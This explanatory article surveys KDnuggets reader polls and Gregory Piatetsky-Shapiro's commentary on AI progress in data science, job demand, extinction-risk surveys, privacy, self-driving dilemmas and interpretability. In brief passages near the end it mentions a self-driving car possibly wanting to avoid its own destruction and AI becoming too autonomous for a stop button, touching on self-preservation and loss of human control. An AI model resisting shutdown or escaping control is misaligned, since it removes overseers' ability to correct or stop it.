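Most groups of voters gave similar answers. In every region, 18% to 20% of voters expected no decline for at least 25 years, but among voters with over 16 years' experience the share was above 35%. Piatetsky-Shapiro suspected that the answers partly reflected voters' temperament, and suggested that polls on such questions should also measure voters' optimism.

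A blog post predicting the extinction of data scientists within ten years prompted another poll in 2021. Over 3,800 people voted, far more than usual. KDnuggets' *Relax! Data Scientists will not go extinct in 10 years* reports that about 50% expected demand for data scientists to increase significantly by 2031, and another 20% expected it to increase somewhat. Only 6.6% expected a significant decrease. But 54% thought the role would change a lot, and 37% thought it would change somewhat.

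This looks much more hopeful than the 2017 result, but Asia's share of voters had grown from 16% to 55%, and Asian readers were the most optimistic. Even with the regional mix of 2017, about two thirds would still have expected demand to increase. The two forecasts are also compatible, because demand could peak in 2026, decline for five years and still be higher in 2031 than in 2021.

### How much data science can AI do in 2026?

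The clearest record of progress comes from MLE-bench, a test that OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle contests. Kaggle is a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. An AI agent receives the task and the data, usually has 24 hours, and earns a medal if its result would have earned one against the human competitors. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each but would need more than ten hours for each of 15 others.

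*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four earlier systems from 2025, the year of the readers' median forecast, won medals in 29% to 44% of the contests. In November 2026 the paper's own agent won medals in 71% of the contests within the standard 24 hours and in 76% within 48 hours. It also beat the median human competitor in 84% of the contests.

On Kaggle, however, someone else has already chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to measure success. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 275 tasks that covered more of the job, from finding data to preparing charts and reports. The best model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, completed 56.7%. It had to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, so some of its failures probably had little to do with data science. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

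Knowledge of a particular industry is harder to test. In October 2025, 29 teams competed for ten days on 17 problems from fields such as insurance and healthcare, using any AI tools they liked. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, later gave the problems to AI systems working alone, and the best would have come ninth. The researchers concluded that human expertise remains essential. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the AI agents had ten minutes per problem. However, teams scored zero on problems they did not submit, which made it easier for the agents to outrank teams that had skipped some.

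In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) graded AI models on 40 complete projects. The models could match good undergraduates, but their results varied more on tasks that needed judgment, and people still had to check the work. That performance is well below Piatetsky-Shapiro's PhD-level standard.

AI companies have automated more of their own work than most employers have. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% according to The Decoder. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

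But writing the code is only part of the work. Anthropic (2026), in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The speed would have doubled if AI had taken over half of the working time and done that work instantly. METR's November estimate of the company's progress is higher, but it also includes causes other than AI.

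The readers' 2015 median was therefore too early, though probably by a few years rather than decades. In spring 2025 AI agents won no medal in most Kaggle contests. By late 2026 they could do much of the modelling and programming that experts did in 2015, but they were less reliable at framing a problem and checking the answer. The 2020 median of 2028–29 now looks plausible. Morik also described the change well, since experts increasingly do the higher-level planning above the automated work.

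### What has happened to the jobs

The number of data scientists in the United States has grown while AI has taken over more of their tasks. It rose 46%, from 168,900 in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, to 245,900 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists*. These figures predate the most capable agents, so they cannot show how those agents affect employment.

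Automation can increase employment if it makes a service cheap enough. If AI halves the human work in each data project and companies respond by ordering three times as many projects, data scientists have 50% more work in total. If companies instead order only 50% more projects, total work falls by 25%.

In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 33.5% more data scientists by 2034, partly because companies are adopting AI, but 5.5% fewer customer service representatives. Its *Fastest growing occupations* ranks data scientists third for 2025–35.

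These projections don't show whether the decline will start in about 2025–26, the median forecast in the 2017 poll. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) gives figures for 2025 and 2035 but none for the years between. Employment could fall for several years after 2026 and still reach the projected level by 2035.

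## Polls and commentary on AI's dangers, ethics and social effects

### The singularity poll of 2009

Most KDnuggets polls on the future of AI asked when something would happen. In August 2009 KDnuggets asked whether it would be good. Some scientists, the site explained, worried that machines would become smarter than humans and wanted limits on AI research to prevent this. Others thought superintelligent machines would help people. Readers could choose among four answers, and 144 voted:

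| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will never become smarter than humans | 60 | 42% |
| They will, but they will be our friends | 15 | 10% |
| They will, and they will be dangerous, so we should ban some AI research now | 6 | 4% |
| They will and we can't control it, because a worldwide ban on AI research is impossible | 63 | 44% |

A majority, 84 voters, expected machines to surpass humans. The share of voters who chose "never" was seven percentage points lower than in the 2002 robot poll, but with so few votes the gap could easily be due to chance.

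The answer options combined three questions: whether smarter machines will come, whether they will be dangerous, and what people should do about them. Only the first got a clear answer from every voter. The most popular option did not cover whether such machines would be good or bad, so readers who dreaded them but thought a ban hopeless could choose it, as could readers who looked forward to them. The number of voters who expected danger could therefore be from 6 to 69 (4% to 48%). No option suited readers who saw a danger and wanted safety research instead of a ban.

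Among the 21 voters who said "good" or "bad", optimists led by more than two to one, but that ratio is also not a reliable measure of how many voters were optimists or pessimists. Pessimists who doubted that a ban would work had an obvious reason to pick the fourth answer, while optimists had an answer that suited them.

The 2009 poll mentioned only "a danger", which could be much milder than an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. KDnuggets' list of its poll articles from 2014 to 2021 contains nothing closer to a question about existential risk.

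### Does experience make people more worried?

In July 2017 KDnuggets asked how increased automation and AI would affect society. Of 588 voters, 59% expected society to become better and 14% worse, according to KDnuggets' *Optimism about AI improving society is high, but drops with experience*. The rest expected no significant change or were not sure. A global survey had recently found nearly the same share of optimists, 61%.

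Voters also said how long they had been developing AI, machine learning or similar systems. More than 60% of those with under four years' experience were optimistic, but optimism was significantly lower among those with more experience. The shares answering "no change" and "not sure" showed no significant trend with experience, so a larger share of the experienced voters must have been pessimistic.

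KDnuggets called this finding "unsettling" and compared it with the history of climate change. Some experts were warning about warming in the 1970s, but the public and politicians took another 20 to 30 years to pay attention. Piatetsky-Shapiro made a similar comparison under his own name in 2018.

The climate analogy is a good argument for listening to warnings early, since a society that waits for certainty may lose decades, but it gives less reason to trust these poll respondents. Climate scientists were warning about the thing they studied, and other scientists could check their measurements. Someone who has built AI systems for ten years knows a lot about how they fail, but whether society improves also depends on employers, voters and governments, which a developer may understand no better than anyone else.

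The experienced voters may also have differed from the novices in other ways, such as age, which KDnuggets did not report. Experienced readers were also not more pessimistic about everything. In the poll on demand for data scientists a few months later, those with over 16 years' experience were the most likely to expect no decline for at least 25 years.

### What AI researchers and the public think of extinction

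If building AI makes people more worried, AI researchers should be among the most worried, but surveys of them seem to contradict each other. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But only 3% of the researchers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry, and it was not among their top ten concerns.

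Both results can be right because the questions differ. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future may still worry most about harm that AI is doing now. Responsible AI UK's figure counts only people's main worry, so it does not show that the other 97% thought extinction very unlikely.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers objected to how the extinction questions were framed and to the survey's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The framing objection is more serious because a change of wording moved the result by 13 percentage points, though even the lowest figure was more than a third of respondents.

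In the same survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The KDnuggets polls allowed only one answer per person, so someone with both views could reasonably have chosen the hopeful answer in either poll, and their worry would not have appeared in the results.

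People have also mistaken forecasts of timing for judgments about danger. Oren Etzioni used his 2016 survey, in which no fellow expected superintelligence within ten years, to argue that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe published a reply saying that experts were worried. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* quotes their point that Russell, who was worried about superintelligence, had himself voted for "more than 25 years" as the time it would take to arrive.

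YouGov found that 18% of Americans were "very concerned" and 28% "somewhat concerned" about AI ending the human race, while 10% thought it impossible. AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons. In a 2022 survey of 1,400 technology professionals, described in Nextgov's *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses ‘Existential Threat’ to Humanity* (2022), a similar share, 49%, said that AI innovations could lead to human extinction. But respondents could agree with that whether they thought the chance was one in a million or one in two. None of these surveys has answers from both experts and laypeople to the same question, so they don't show whether worry rises with expertise.

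### Privacy and the name "data mining"

KDnuggets polled its readers about the possible effects of data mining on people long before it polled them about superintelligence. The site's first poll, in March 2000, asked whether they were concerned that web mining, the analysis of people's behaviour online, would compromise their privacy. Most respondents in what KDnuggets (2000) called an "unscientific sample of 114 data miners" were moderately to strongly concerned. One commenter was less worried about the technology than about "abuses of my data".

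Three years later the issue was government surveillance. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research programme to link government and private databases in the search for terrorists, and the press usually described it as "data mining". In *Is data mining being perceived as a threat to civil liberties?* (2003), Piatetsky-Shapiro accepted that TIA raised legitimate privacy concerns but opposed banning the programme because it was only proposing research. He argued that the main concern was gathering everyone's personal information in one database. He said data mining was just one way of looking at the information afterwards, and banning it made as much sense as banning "arithmetic addition".

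The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich disagreed with this kind of defence in a comment under KDnuggets' *Is Data Mining a Threat to Civil Liberties* (2003). He wrote that data mining could have terrible consequences if people abused it, and that calling it "just a technology" did nothing to prevent that. His objection is strong because a government gains much more from a huge database if it also has software to find suspects in it, so collection and mining are hard to separate. Another commenter, whose former student worked on TIA, supported Piatetsky-Shapiro on the facts, saying that the analysts would mainly run ordinary database queries because there were too few known terrorists to train a predictive model.

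In the poll, 38% of 124 voters thought many people perceived data mining as a threat to civil liberties because of TIA, and 36% thought only a few privacy advocates did. Another 10% said no, and 15% had never heard of the programme. Piatetsky-Shapiro commented that this "confirms my feeling" about how people perceived the field (KDnuggets, 2003). The poll is poor evidence of that, since the voters were data miners guessing what others thought, but it does show that many of them worried about their field's reputation. SIGKDD, the professional society Piatetsky-Shapiro had co-founded, was worried too. In July its executive committee published an open letter, and he reused its title in his newsletter item *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties* (2003).

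When a Pentagon advisory committee proposed requiring written authorisation for data mining that involved people in the United States, only 15% of 110 voters in a KDnuggets poll supported the restriction. Almost half (48%) thought it went too far and would hinder security, and about a third did not know how to balance such limits with security.

In 2006 Piatetsky-Shapiro asked readers about the National Security Agency's collection of records of nearly all domestic American phone calls. They could approve because mining the records "can catch terrorists", or disapprove because it both invaded privacy and would not work. The question had the same kind of flaw as the singularity poll, since it offered no suitable answer to anyone who thought the programme effective but wrong.

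By August 2007, Piatetsky-Shapiro was asking whether the name "data mining" had become tainted. In KDnuggets' *Is "Data Mining" tainted?*, 41% of 195 voters thought the name was still fine to use, 26% preferred "knowledge discovery", 19% preferred "predictive analytics" and 12% did not care. Voters who preferred another name did not necessarily think "data mining" was tainted, and some commenters objected to it simply because it was vague.

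Several readers suspected that the name's reputation had suffered more in the United States than elsewhere. Piatetsky-Shapiro found a difference, "but not as strong as I thought", with 35% of American voters and 44% of the others considering the name fine. Judging by these figures, only about 65 Americans voted, so the gap could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for "predictive analytics", which 29% of Americans preferred, twice the share among other voters.

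### Whom should a self-driving car save?

In a poll reported in January 2017, KDnuggets asked readers what a self-driving car should do if it is going fast between a mountain and a cliff and five pedestrians suddenly appear in front of it. The car can go over the cliff, killing its one passenger, or drive straight on and probably kill most of the pedestrians. KDnuggets' *The Surprising Ethics of Humans and Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reports that 34% of 667 voters wanted the car to swerve, 30% wanted it to drive on and 36% did not know. Among Asian voters, 52% did not know.

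In a second question, KDnuggets asked whether readers would ride in a car programmed to kill its passenger in some cases. 24% said they would and 62% said they would not. The readers who chose swerving were more willing to ride in such a car, although KDnuggets had expected them to be less willing. The site called this the "morally consistent choice".

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found people less consistent. Their participants wanted cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a crowd but, as Claims Journal's *Benefits of Self-Driving Cars Weighed Against Moral Issues* (2017) put it, "just don't want to get into that car". The KDnuggets votes do not contradict this, because even if every reader willing to ride had also chosen swerving, nearly three in ten of those who chose swerving would have been unwilling to ride or unsure. The KDnuggets article's opening summary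 also goes too far in comparing readers' willingness to ride in the two kinds of car, because the poll never asked about riding in a car that always protects its passenger.

A commenter called Chipmonkey proposed that the car should minimise either the risk to whoever is in the most danger or the average risk. These rules can conflict. Suppose the passenger has a 95% chance of dying if the car swerves, and each of five pedestrians has an 80% chance if it doesn't. Under the first rule the car drives on, because 80% is lower than 95%, even though an average of four people die that way, compared with about one if it swerves. The second rule makes it swerve.

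Philip Jarnhus doubted that a self-driving car would ever go too fast to stop on such a road. The philosopher Patrick Lin accepts that dramatic cases are rare but thinks the underlying problem will arise "many times a day". He made the point in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, an article about an online experiment in which about 2.3 million volunteers judged similar dilemmas. His argument makes the poll relevant beyond its unlikely cliff scenario, because the room a car leaves a cyclist also affects how risk is distributed.

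Piatetsky-Shapiro commented that a self-driving car might at some point become intelligent enough to want to avoid its own destruction. He asked readers to imagine an empty car that must either break a pedestrian's toe or wreck itself. He mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety before a robot's survival, and called the boundary cases "very tricky".

### How often must a model be understandable?

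In a 2018 poll, KDnuggets asked people who built machine-learning models how often it had been important that humans could understand the models. Of over 500 voters, 37% said always, 48% said frequently and 2% said never, according to KDnuggets' *How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?* (2018). Academic researchers were the most likely to answer "always". Students were the least concerned, though 76% of them chose "always" or "frequently".

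The site had expected Europeans to care most, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had taken effect in May. But 88.5% of voters in the US and Canada answered "always" or "frequently", compared with 81.9% in Europe. With about 180 voters in one group and 170 in the other, the difference may be due to chance.

Some lawyers and researchers read the GDPR as giving people a "right to explanation" when an algorithm makes a decision about them. In *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (KDnuggets, 2018), Piatetsky-Shapiro concluded that the law probably did not require explanations of algorithms' output, though experts disagreed. The poll can't show whether his readers' models would have satisfied such a right, because voters said only that understanding was important, and a developer may understand a model that a rejected loan applicant does not.

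### Piatetsky-Shapiro on hype, AGI and human control

In SuperDataScience's *Insights from the Co-Founder of KDNuggets* (July 2018), Piatetsky-Shapiro said the capabilities of deep learning were growing at an "amazing rate" but "AI hype is growing even faster". He was sceptical of "citizen data scientists", people who analyse data with easy tools and no training, and asked whether anyone would want a citizen dentist. He thought trained experts or fully automated systems should do the work, because untrained people could easily draw wrong conclusions from half-automated tools.

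In the same interview he said he had "no idea" when AGI would arrive, although KDnuggets had published its readers' forecasts only six months earlier. He called AlphaZero's chess a "sneak preview" of AGI. The program had surpassed every human player after about four hours of playing against itself, and some of its moves struck him, a former chess player, as "completely inhuman". He expected people to struggle to understand why an AGI did what it did. Chess is a limited preview, because anyone can see who won a game. In most other work, people who do not understand a decision may also be unable to tell whether it was a good one.

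He went further in *Anticipating the next move in data science* (November 2018), an interview with Thomson Reuters. He said people could manage AI in the short term but would eventually be too slow and not capable enough. His example was Google's self-driving car. Google replaced the steering wheel with a big stop button after finding in tests that a backup driver could not react fast enough in an emergency. He thought people would need a similar button for other AI systems, but even that "may not be enough if AI system is sufficiently autonomous". He said the long term might be two years away in some areas and 50 or 100 in others.

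This is the closest he came in these interviews to the worry that humans could lose control of AI. His argument was mainly about human limits. He did not suggest that a machine might resist being switched off, although his comment on the self-driving car had hinted at this, and he did not mention extinction in the interview. In a note he added on KDnuggets, he imagined that automation might leave perhaps half of all people unemployed in perhaps 50 years. The good outcome might include a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and AI technology that solves climate change. For the bad outcome, he referred readers to the "many apocalyptic movies". Judging by the slow response to climate change, he expected politicians to do little until the problem became severe.

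By 2021 he was also worried about how deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, would affect what the public could trust. He mentioned this in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Gregory Piatetsky, President, KDnuggets* but did not elaborate. In the same interview he described deep learning as "very data-hungry" because it needed labelled examples that were hard or impossible to get for many important uses. He named transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, as one possible remedy and gave the language model GPT-3 as an example.

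### The 2023 interview

Piatetsky-Shapiro's longest discussion of AI's social effects was in his 2023 interview with KDnuggets, after he had retired. He was excited that the science fiction of his childhood was becoming real, but sad for people who create content for a living. He said that social networks had already shown the dangers of optimising for attention, and that AI is "extremely good at optimizing". He said AI might, within a few years or even months, produce videos that many people would want to watch non-stop, and he compared such content to a "digital drug".

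He expected people and AI to work well together only for a short time, and again used chess to explain why. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for a time teams of humans and computers played better than either alone. But chess programs kept improving much faster than people, and a grandmaster soon had nothing to add. The comparison is most convincing for jobs that, like chess, have a fixed goal and plenty of feedback. In many jobs, somebody first has to decide what is worth doing.

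He stressed unemployment more than any other danger in both 2018 and 2023. AI could "potentially take over most jobs", he said, and he was "very concerned" that job losses and growing inequality would destabilise societies and destroy democracies. He said this would not happen that year, but that technology trends were pointing that way. He didn't explain how much unemployment a democracy could survive or why governments would fail to share the gains, and the threat to democracy depends on both.

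He suggested some form of universal basic income, together with a focus on developing human creativity, as a possible long-term solution. He thought it would be hard to bring about without political activism, and told readers concerned about AI to learn about it, get involved and vote.
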